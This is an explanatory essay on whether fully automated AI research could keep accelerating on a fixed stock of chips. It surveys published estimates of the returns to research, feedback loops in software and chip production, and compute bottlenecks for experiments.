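# Whether automated research can sustain its own growth without automated chip and energy production

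## What would it mean for research labor to accumulate?

Research labor is the work of having, testing and developing ideas. Until recently people did nearly all of it, and its supply grew only as fast as societies could train and hire researchers. AI systems now do a growing share, most visibly inside the companies that build them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects some of the companies' own figures. AI systems wrote a few percent of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. The share of the company's research and development work that they did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If this continues until AI systems do all the research, the supply of research labor will depend on computers, and the question is whether the results of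 that research would then increase the supply further.

Research labor might accumulate because software costs almost nothing to copy. Once a company has one AI system that can do a researcher's job, it can start a second in seconds, while a second human researcher takes decades to raise and educate. But every running copy needs chips and electricity, and people build the chip factories, power plants and data centers. The number of AI researchers at work at any moment is therefore limited by the stock of chips.

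The cap that chips place on automated research labor is already high. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025), starts from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations per second. With software as capable and efficient as the brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. Chan and colleagues give a higher estimate, that at running costs like those of today's systems, a single leading developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it employs. Both estimates assume software that can do a researcher's whole job, and neither subtracts the chips needed to serve paying customers.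 Even if both are heavily discounted, automation would bring a very large one-time increase in research labor. Whether research labor keeps growing after that depends on what raises the cap.

### Inputs that grow with output

Growth economists call an input accumulable if more output leads to more of that input, a definition given in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Machines are accumulable because a society that produces more can set more aside to build them. Human workers in rich countries are not, because extra output there makes people richer without increasing their number.

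The distinction matters because any number of factories can use the same idea at once. Suppose a country doubles its workers and machines but learns nothing new. It can build and staff a second copy of every factory, so output doubles. If its technology also improves, output more than doubles. When workers, machines and technology all grow with output, each round of growth makes possible a proportionally larger one, and growth speeds up unless new ideas become far harder to find.

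Davidson argues that something like this happened over most of history, as more ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880 in developed countries, where families began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Output per person in the leading economies has since grown at a roughly constant 2% a year. Data for the early centuries are poor, and Davidson concedes that most papers on very long-run growth prefer a different explanation, a single structural change around the Industrial Revolution. The loop is probably only part of the explanation.

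AI could make labor accumulable again. Davidson imagines that Google announces robots that can do any task a human laborer can do, at lower cost. Total labor would then be human labor plus robot labor, and a society could increase it by investing output in more robots. This scenario is demanding because the robots must be able to do everything, including making more robots.

In the same year, Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* proposed a narrower milestone called PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), meaning AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He argues that a shortage of minds limits innovation, so AI that could fill this shortage in research would be enough to transform the world, and nobody needs to settle what "artificial general intelligence" means. He describes a feedback loop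 in which more ideas lead to more PASTA systems, which produce more ideas.

That loop is one step shorter than its source in *The Duplicator*, an earlier essay in the same series, where Karnofsky considered a machine that instantly copies people. In the original loop, ideas lead to more output, output to more people, and people to more ideas. In a worked example, 100 people produce 100 units of resources a year, and making each duplicate takes ten units. In a footnote, Karnofsky calls the step from output to people crucial and warns that standard growth models often lack it.

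For an AI system, the ten units are chips, the building that houses them and a supply of power. The shorter loop leaves implicit where these come from. An idea can lead to more AI systems in two ways. The first is to make the software need less computing power, so that the same chips can run more copies. Karnofsky's account allows for this, since he expects PASTA systems to find cheaper ways to make more of themselves. The second is to raise output, which somebody can then spend on more chips. That route depends on mines, factories and building sites, and it is unclear whether PASTA includes the work done there. If building a chip factory counts as an activity "needed to speed up" technology, the milestone is much broader than it sounds. If it does not count, people still have to carry out one step of the loop.

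### Three ways to get more AI research labor

A piece of accounting separates these routes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the total amount of AI labor as the compute devoted to AI research multiplied by the computational efficiency of the AI. Compute here means the capacity to run calculations, and it depends in turn on how many chips there are and how much each can do. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, which gives an identity:

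growth of AI research labor = growth in the number of chips + growth in chip quality + growth in software efficiency

The number of chips includes only those that have power and are assigned to research. Chip quality is the number of calculations each chip performs per second. Software efficiency is how much research of a given standard a given amount of calculation produces. Compute multiplied by software efficiency is called effective compute.

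Suppose that in one year the number of chips doubles, newer generations raise average chip quality by half, and better software cuts the computation needed for a day's research to a third. Research labor then grows 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9 times. If every chip factory had closed on the first day of that year, the software improvements alone would still have tripled research labor. Research labor can therefore grow while the stock of chips stays fixed, so the fact that every copy of an AI needs a chip does not settle the dispute.

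A company can get more research chips by taking them away from customers, but only until it has moved them all. The identity also counts every improvement as more workers. Ord observes that a model built this way describes an explosion in the amount of labor and leaves out gains in intelligence. AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter, so he treats the model as something of a lower bound on what might happen.

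Each term of the identity corresponds to a feedback loop described in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and the methods that developers apply after training, so the same chips supply more and better research labor. In the chip technology loop, AI increases the compute per chip by taking over the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print their circuits. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips, which run more AI. Forethought's central example covers mining and transporting raw materials, as well as building and running the factories. Power plants belong in this loop too, because the chips need electricity to run.

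| Loop | What grows | Physical work | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software efficiency | None beyond keeping existing data centers running | About three months to train a leading model, less for later adjustments |
| Chip technology | Chip quality | Hardware experiments, refitting of factories, printing of new chips | Many months |
| Chip production | Number of powered chips | Nearly all of it: mining, transport, construction, factory work | Years for a new chip factory |

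Forethought classes chip technology as "virtual", meaning that AI without robots could do the work. This is fair for the cognitive work but slightly oversimplifies the full loop, because a better design adds nothing to research labor until a factory has manufactured it in quantity, and today people run the factory. The chip technology loop can run without additional factories, just as the software loop can run without additional data centers, but both need people to keep the existing facilities running.

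A loop can be closed in this sense even while people still work around it. It is closed if its results increase its own inputs without needing more of anything that only people can increase. The software loop would close when AI systems can do all of AI research, provided that research doesn't need growing amounts of anything else. The chip production loop would close only when machines also do the physical work.

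### How much progress a researcher buys

Closing a loop says nothing about its strength. A larger workforce makes more discoveries, but the remaining discoveries may be harder. Economists capture this contest with an idea production equation, which goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995. In Trammell and Korinek's notation,

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) × L^λ

where A is the level of a technology, L is the research input, and ∝ means "is proportional to". For the software loop, A is software efficiency.

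The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Ord uses the established name for this, the fishing-out effect, after a lake where the first boats take the easy fish. If β is 1, a technology twice as advanced improves at half the percentage rate for the same research effort. The exponent λ measures how well the work can be divided among many researchers. Two teams may find the same thing, and large groups spend time on coordination. People in the field call these effects stepping on each other's toes. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the rate of progress.

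During long stretches of steady growth, only the ratio of λ to β matters. Each doubling of cumulative research effort then yields λ/β doublings of the technology's efficiency. This ratio, r, is called the returns to research. If r is 2, doubling effort doubles efficiency twice, and if r is 0.5, it takes two doublings of effort to double efficiency once.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research labor grows in proportion to software efficiency, so A can replace L in the equation and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and λ is 0.6. With β at 0.3, r is 2, and the next two doublings take just under 10 months and about 8 months. With β at 1.2, r is 0.5, and they take about 18 months and 28 months. In both cases AI improves AI and research labor never stops growing, but the percentage rate of progress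 rises in the first case and falls in the second. If r were exactly 1, every doubling would take 12 months.

(Ord's paper also has a quantity called r, but there it stands for 1 + λ − β. The two definitions give different numbers and cross 1 at the same point.)

Taken literally, the equation for the accelerating case implies infinitely many doublings in a little over five years, because the doubling times shrink by the same proportion each round. Ord traces this absurd result to the assumption that improvement is continuous. In reality, each round takes time because someone has to design and train the next system. Ord proves that if this time cannot fall below some minimum, progress may be faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time. An r above 1 therefore means that progress accelerates over some range, before delays and physical limits intervene.

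Some researchers estimate r by dividing a technology's growth rate by the growth rate of the research that goes into it, as *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) describes in a survey of methods. The calculation is simple in principle, but deciding what to count is difficult. Studies have measured inputs in dollars or full-time researchers and outputs in patents or productivity, but none of these measures exactly matches the quantities in the equation. Forethought cites estimates of r for AI software both above and below 1.

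Trammell and Korinek note that the best-known estimates of λ/β do not show whether both exponents are high or both are low. The difference matters for automation. If research labor grows a thousandfold, from thousands of human researchers to millions of AI ones, progress initially becomes about 63 times as fast with λ at 0.6 but about 4 times as fast with λ at 0.2, and a suitable β gives the same r in either case. A meta-analysis described in *Estimating Idea Production* found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs, which points toward a lower λ, but that evidence comes from human researchers. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI may waste less, because a developer can use extra compute to run larger, well-integrated systems instead of more separate ones, and can copy its best researcher instead of hiring the next best.

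All of this treats labor as the only input to research. AI researchers also use chips to test their ideas, and if a growing workforce needs to run more tests, the fixed stock of chips again becomes a limit.

### Existence, self-sustenance and economic growth

People who say that automated research "feeds on itself" may mean any of three things, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

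The mildest claim, that a loop exists, is hard to dispute but does not imply much. Chan and colleagues point out that engineers have long used better chips to run better chip design tools. But people did most of the work in that loop, and better chips did not increase their number. Full automation would remove that particular limit.

A stronger claim is that the loop sustains itself, so that its gains at least keep pace with the rising difficulty of further gains. For software on fixed chips, this requires an r of 1 or more. Below 1, the loop still amplifies growth that comes from elsewhere. Suppose r is 0.5 and people expand total compute at a steady 40% a year. In the long run, software efficiency grows half as fast as research labor, and research labor grows at the sum of the compute and software rates. Research labor therefore settles at 80% growth a year (treating the percentages as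 continuous rates), so automation has doubled its growth rate. If people stop adding compute, the steady growth ends and progress dwindles as in the earlier example. An observer who saw only the 80% could mistake the loop for a self-sustaining one, so it is more useful to ask what would happen to research labor if the supply of chips stopped growing.

Trammell and Korinek make the strongest claim, which concerns the whole economy. They distinguish self-improving machines, which automated research provides, from self-replicating machines, which require automated production. They find that self-replication would raise economic growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone has ambiguous effects. If β exceeds λ, they write, growth in the very long run still needs "a growing supply of hands to build these chips".

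*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with two kinds of feedback. In the technological kind, progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive. In the economic kind, higher output pays for more research. Growth keeps accelerating if the two together outweigh diminishing returns, so a software loop that is too weak to sustain itself could still be part of a self-sustaining combination.

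A strong software loop could run for some time inside data centers while the output of farms, building firms and hospitals grew much as before. Davidson's 2021 report defines "explosive growth" as gross world product rising by more than 30% a year. He concluded that AI would have to speed up the automation of a very wide range of tasks to reach that rate, in producing goods and services and deploying new technologies as well as in research.

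## Can AI research labor grow if the number of chips stays fixed?

AI research labor can still grow through better software if the number of chips stays fixed. The dispute is about whether that growth would speed up or fade, and how far it could go. The answer depends largely on the returns to research, r, and on whether r would keep its past value if the number of chips stopped growing.

### The condition for acceleration

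Let S stand for software efficiency and C for the chips that a company assigns to running AI researchers, which stay constant. If AI does all the research, research labor is C × S, and the idea production equation becomes

growth rate of S ∝ C^λ × S^(λ−β)

Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1, stay the same length if r is 1, and get longer if r is below 1.

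A larger stock of chips speeds up the loop but doesn't change whether it fades. With λ at 0.6, a company with twice as many chips would progress about 1.5 times as fast at every level of efficiency. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which higher baseline research productivity speeds up progress without changing whether improvements amplify one another. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence that r is above 1.

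Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work through both cases in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their example, the available chips can run only one AI researcher at first, and it writes one paper a month. It takes two papers to double efficiency, so that the same chips can run two AI researchers. Each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in the fading case, and one and a half times as many in the accelerating case. The table shows their example through the fourth doubling.

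| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Fading: papers needed | Fading: months | Accelerating: papers needed | Accelerating: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The workforce doubles each time, and the number of papers needed grows faster than that only in the fading case. The r defined earlier is about 0.6 in the fading case and about 1.7 in the accelerating one. The chips can run 16 AI researchers after 16 months in the first case and after five and a half months in the second.

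So research labor grew sixteenfold even where the loop was too weak to sustain itself. Eth and Davidson give a more realistic version, in which AI has just taken over all research and the first doubling of software takes one month. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, and software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They guess that this gain is similar to the current yearly gain from software and hardware together. With r at 3, the doublings after the first would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. An r below 1 would rule out a runaway process but still allow a year of very rapid change.

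Efficiency gains are easiest to convert into labor if all progress reduces the compute needed to run AI, because doubling efficiency then doubles the number of copies the same chips can run. But a lot of progress makes training more efficient, which gives developers a more capable system instead of more copies. Chan and colleagues use the same equation for this case by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the efficiency gain, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

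*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats this step as a separate link in the loop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a condition in which the strength of the loop depends on how much AI capabilities rise when algorithms improve, multiplied by how much those capabilities speed up research. If a 1% gain in efficiency added only 0.5% to useful research labor, λ would have to be more than twice β for progress to accelerate. And if capabilities approached a ceiling, algorithms could keep improving at an accelerating rate while the capabilities of the AI systems did not.

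### Estimating r from past progress

Nobody has observed a fully automated research field, so the estimates of r are based on research done by humans. Applying them to automated research assumes that r describes how a technology responds to research effort, whether humans or AI supply it.

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson need two growth rates. They measure software growth by how quickly the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen. The computation needed to run a leading image recognition system fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled every 15 months. The efficiency of training language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a language model of given quality halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, partly because of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins.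 They settle on an efficiency doubling time of about six months for both training and running models.

The growth of research effort is harder to measure. For computer vision, they use an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which estimated effort from the number of researchers in the field and found an r of about 1.4. For algorithms in general, they divide a typical improvement of 28% a year by the roughly 7% growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives an r of about 4, which they say readers should treat with extra caution.

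They then adjust these estimates, most of which leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run and only partly capture new capabilities. Either omission might mean that the true r is up to twice as high, so their best guess for recent years is 1 to 4. They lower this range to 0.5 to 2 for the case where hardware stays fixed, because some past discoveries may have depended on having more computing power each year. They conclude that acceleration is "at least decently likely" but that they cannot be confident either way. Their caution is warranted, because the final range runs from half the threshold of 1 to twice it.

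*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives newer estimates, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. Only the estimate for language models has a 90% interval entirely above 1, and the lower bound of that interval is barely above 1.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
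| Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Eth and Davidson, from Epoch AI |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 | not given | Eth and Davidson, from Epoch AI |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given | Eth and Davidson, from Epoch AI |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | not given | Eth and Davidson, from Epoch AI |

Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and they recommend experiments as the best way to get better evidence. They measure research labor by counting the people who have published papers in a field. Chan and colleagues point out that a narrow definition of the field leaves out people in neighboring areas whose work also drives progress, while a broad one includes people who contribute little. If these groups grow at different rates, the estimate of r is wrong,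 and it is hard to tell whether it is too high or too low. Existing estimates also use training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently they run.

Growth in compute may also explain part of the apparent return to research effort, and that growth would stop if the number of chips stayed fixed. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of compute and small gains when they train with little. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a study that retrained older designs to separate the effect of research from the effect of scale. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only a factor of about 2.6, or roughly 9% a year, did not depend on scale. Comparing that rate with the recent growth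 of research staff at leading companies would put r near 0.1.

This figure is too pessimistic for a company that starts a software loop today, because the company would keep its very large current scale and could continue to find methods suited to it. But it would lose the new opportunities that each larger generation of computers has brought, so r on fixed chips is probably lower than the historical r. Other errors may offset this. Chan and colleagues note that one genius may achieve what no number of mediocre researchers could. If so, gains in capability add more research labor than the standard equation implies.

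### While people still do part of the research

The estimates so far describe a loop in which AI does all the research. The companies have not reached that point, though automation is moving quickly. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI does under only high-level supervision has risen to 26%. The company calculated this from a catalogue of 378 kinds of task, weighted by the staff time spent on each. OpenAI reports using AI assistance in nearly every part of the company, including the training and evaluation of new models. Google reports using AI, to differing degrees, in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas.

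AI can also complete longer research tasks. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems could complete only seconds-long AI research tasks in 2023 and now complete some that take human experts hours to days. In some settings, AI is better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work. One automated pipeline produced ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference, where standards can be somewhat lower than at the main conference. However, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are not yet large enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but that newer systems are probably approaching that level. A tentative extrapolation suggests that by mid-2028, AI will complete research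 projects that take a person months.

Tadepalli models this period of partial automation. The standard equation adds up research labor as if enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one. Taken literally, it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli replaces the single pool of labor with a large set of research tasks. At any time AI can do some share of them, and only people can do the rest. The number of human researchers and the compute for running AI both stay fixed, so software progress can help in two ways:

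- Efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of compute supplies on the tasks AI can do. Gains in efficiency work like population growth among AI researchers.
- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of work on one kind limits research as a whole. Research capacity therefore cannot exceed either the combined supply of human and AI labor or the level at which the human-only tasks become the bottleneck.

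Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to supply the work of 9,000 more, and its AI can do 90% of research tasks. Its research capacity then equals that of 10,000 people. The figures here assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline. If the AI becomes able to do 99% of the tasks but its efficiency doesn't change, capacity stays at 10,000, because the same compute is spread over more work. If the AI still does 90% of the tasks but becomes ten times as efficient, capacity rises to about 64,000. A thousandfold gain in efficiency raises it to about 310,000. Further gains can't raise it above about 370,000, because the 1,000 people doing the remaining 10% of tasks limit the total.

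The same formula suggests that the process is still at an early stage. If Anthropic's 26% were the full share of tasks that AI could do, even unlimited AI labor would little more than double the company's research capacity. The comparison is loose, because AI also helps with work that people supervise more closely.

Progress therefore accelerates indefinitely in Tadepalli's model only if two conditions hold:

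efficiency: λη > β

capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

The exponents λ and β mean the same as before. When the level of technology rises by 1%, η is the percentage gain in efficiency and μ is the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only people can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, lies between zero and one and is higher when tasks replace one another more easily. With a higher σ, capability can improve more slowly without becoming the bottleneck. Dividing the left side of each condition by the right gives a return for efficiency and a return for capability. Both must exceed 1, and the smaller one determines the acceleration in the long run.

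The efficiency return is r applied to the cost of running AI. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth, giving half the weight to the falling cost of running open models on a test of graduate-level science questions. The average is about 2.5-fold growth a year, while research staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second, both as continuous rates, gives 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The cost of running models alone would give about 1.36, but the slow growth in scale-independent efficiency pulls the average down.

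No one has a full list of research tasks from which to measure capability, so Tadepalli uses time horizons from the evaluation group METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to growth in training compute, which would stop if the number of chips stayed fixed. Tadepalli then estimates how much research work consists of long tasks. In the baseline estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting capability return is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

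That number is far from 1, but it is uncertain. Tadepalli estimates the distribution of long tasks from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours. With a cutoff of one hour instead of four, the same method gives a capability return of about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clearer goals and more automatic scoring than most real research. Still, capability would become the main constraint only if it improved much more slowly than the baseline estimate.

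Tadepalli combined the uncertainties by running 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that span the published evidence. Capability and efficiency both improved fast enough in 49% of the simulations, only capability did in 37%, only efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in 7%. Tadepalli says that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the result reflects the chosen ranges and the data come from a period when people did most of the research. A more robust finding is that the efficiency return was lower than the capability return in 80% of simulations. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth accelerated, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Better data on how quickly AI gets cheaper to run would reduce the uncertainty more than better data on all the other inputs combined.

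The model also has large gaps. It includes only the compute used to run AI researchers, leaving out the compute used to test their ideas and train their successors. AI that becomes better than any human at choosing research directions counts only as more efficient at that task, which may understate its effect. The model also cannot describe full automation, because humans always do some of the tasks in it. If AI did take over every task, the capability condition would no longer apply, leaving the old condition, r above 1, which is harder to meet on Tadepalli's estimates.

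### How fast and how far

If r stays well above 1, the acceleration could be quick. Chan and colleagues calculate how long AI progress would take to become ten times as fast as today, assuming full automation and no bottleneck other than diminishing returns. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then raises the pace by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long, and a tenfold speed-up takes about eight and a half doublings. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which puts the total at roughly a year and a half.

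This calculation uses a surprisingly high λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Most growth models assume that duplicated work keeps λ at or below 1. If λ is 0.6 and r is unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years. The schedule therefore depends heavily on λ, which estimates of r do not determine.

Chan and colleagues' calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump that would come from adding a very large AI workforce all at once. The price of running AI at a given level of performance has been falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, and much of this comes from better software. Their paper suggests that even at the current pace of efficiency improvements, full automation would expand the AI research workforce 100-fold in months or years,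 whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, account for both the initial jump and an eventual limit. They start from AI that can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labor by 900, but they expect software progress to become only 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, partly because the compute for experiments does not grow with the labor.

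Their median for r after this jump is 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They start with the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable systems. Improvements after training raise it to about 4. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute stays fixed, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer exploit each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because people and weaker AI will have found many of the easier improvements before full automation. Several of these steps rest on judgment, and a modest change in any of them could move the median below 1.

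Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond the first fully automated AI researchers before reaching its limit. They suppose that the first AI able to automate all AI research will take about 10^28 calculations to train, and they put a human's learning over 30 years at about 10^24. This suggests that training could become roughly 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. Their estimate also allows for improvements beyond that, because human learning is probably far from optimal. People see little data relative to the number of connections in their brains, spend most of their time on things unrelated to their jobs and communicate slowly.

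This is the most speculative part of their model. The largest improvement in training efficiency they could find in Epoch's data was about two orders of magnitude, over three years, for systems at the level of GPT-2. The acceleration would also end well before software reached its limit, because they assume that r falls steadily to zero as the limit approaches. An r that starts at 1.2 would drop below 1 about a sixth of the way there, after roughly two orders of magnitude of improvement. Progress would then slow, though from a very high speed.

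In their simulations, Davidson and Houlden find about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They measure these years at the recent pace of overall AI progress, half of which they attribute to software and half to compute. Three years of progress at that pace equals about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. They contrast their view with that of Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that such an acceleration would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. At the median settings, the two sides disagree less about how long progress would keep speeding up than the headline forecasts suggest.

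### The time needed to train each generation

Ord calls the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop the generation time. The doubling time also depends on how much research labor grows in each generation. If a generation takes three months, gains can compound only four times a year. Research labor would then grow 16-fold in a year if each generation doubled it, and 10,000-fold if each generation increased it tenfold.

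Developers could shorten the time between one AI system and the next. Eth and Davidson suggest that if training became 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of three to finish training sooner and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful system. The company could also rely more on changes that need no long training run, such as fine-tuning or better software tools around an existing model. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an acceleration rather than prevent it.

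Davidson and Houlden tested the effect of training time by requiring training to take half as long each time the pace of software progress doubles. In a typical case, one in every six doublings of software then goes toward faster training instead of better AI. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one barely changes. But this version of their model assumes that developers can keep halving the training time, which may not be possible. If training a leading system takes three months today, a tenfold speed-up in software progress would require cutting that to about nine days, and a hundredfold speed-up to less than one day.

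Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall close to zero. The feedback loops that improve AI take very different amounts of time. Redesigning the software tools around a model can take seconds, improving its main training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so Ord expects their gains to run out soon if the rest of the system stays the same.

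If generation time has a floor, and each generation improves AI by a similar proportion, Ord expects growth to speed up at first as AI takes over from people and the loop shortens, then settle at a constant but much faster exponential rate, and finally level off as software approaches its limits. Measurements taken while growth is speeding up could not show how far the process would go, because an r above 1 over a short period is weak evidence that the loop can keep getting shorter. Even the steady phase could be disruptive. In Ord's example, research that ran ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, would deliver a decade of human-paced progress every year.

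## Does research need experiments that only more chips can supply?

The software loop described so far includes only the chips that run AI researchers. Developers also use chips to test ideas, often by training small models and measuring how well they perform. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to such experiments, rather than to final training runs or serving customers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year.

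Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) sets out, then argues against, the objection that a fixed number of chips would eventually slow progress however many AI researchers a company had. Machine learning researchers often can't tell whether an idea works without trying it. A larger AI workforce can design better experiments and waste fewer of them, but eventually there is little waste left to remove. Later discoveries also take more experiments than earlier ones.

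### How high the ceiling is

Davidson makes the objection precise with a constant-elasticity production function, which economists use to describe how labor and machines combine:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labor, each set to 1 at today's level. Davidson sets α, the weight on compute, at 0.5. The substitution parameter ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is zero, the elasticity is one and extra labor always speeds up progress, though by less and less. When ρ is negative, the elasticity is below one and any fixed amount of compute limits how fast progress can go.

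Davidson's main example uses a ρ of −0.2. As L grows, L^−0.2 shrinks toward zero and the labor term disappears, which leaves Y = 0.5^−5 = 32. An unlimited supply of AI researchers, however capable, would therefore make progress only about 30 times as fast as today. The table applies the same formula to other values of ρ.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 1,000 times the labor | Speed with 1,000,000 times the labor | Ceiling |
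|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 13 | 46 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

Davidson was answering a post in which Epoch AI cited an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labor and capital in American manufacturing. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. According to Forethought, economists' estimates of ρ in other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100.

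The ceiling is very sensitive to α, though Davidson treats α as less important than ρ. With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is about 410 if α is 0.3 and only 6 if α is 0.7. If a company allocates its research budget optimally, α equals the share spent on experiment compute. A company that spends most of its research budget on experiments would therefore have a ceiling below 30 at the same ρ.

A speed limit also changes the condition for acceleration. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the two-input function inside the idea production equation, so that λ applies to labor and experiments combined. With the number of chips fixed, software progress accelerates without limit in these cases:

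- If the elasticity is above 1, r must be above 1, as in the model without experiments.
- If the elasticity is exactly 1, r must be above 1/(1 − α), which is 2 when α is 0.5.
- If the elasticity is below 1, β must be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as technology advances.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible because it would let a fixed number of human researchers produce an explosion by themselves. The second condition is also hard to meet. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r are all below 2, so they would meet the first condition but not the second if α is 0.5.

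### Evidence from four companies

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research it wanted to do. As compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, such a company uses more compute per employee. The elasticity is above 1 if compute per employee rises by a larger percentage than the relative price falls, and below 1 if it rises by a smaller percentage.

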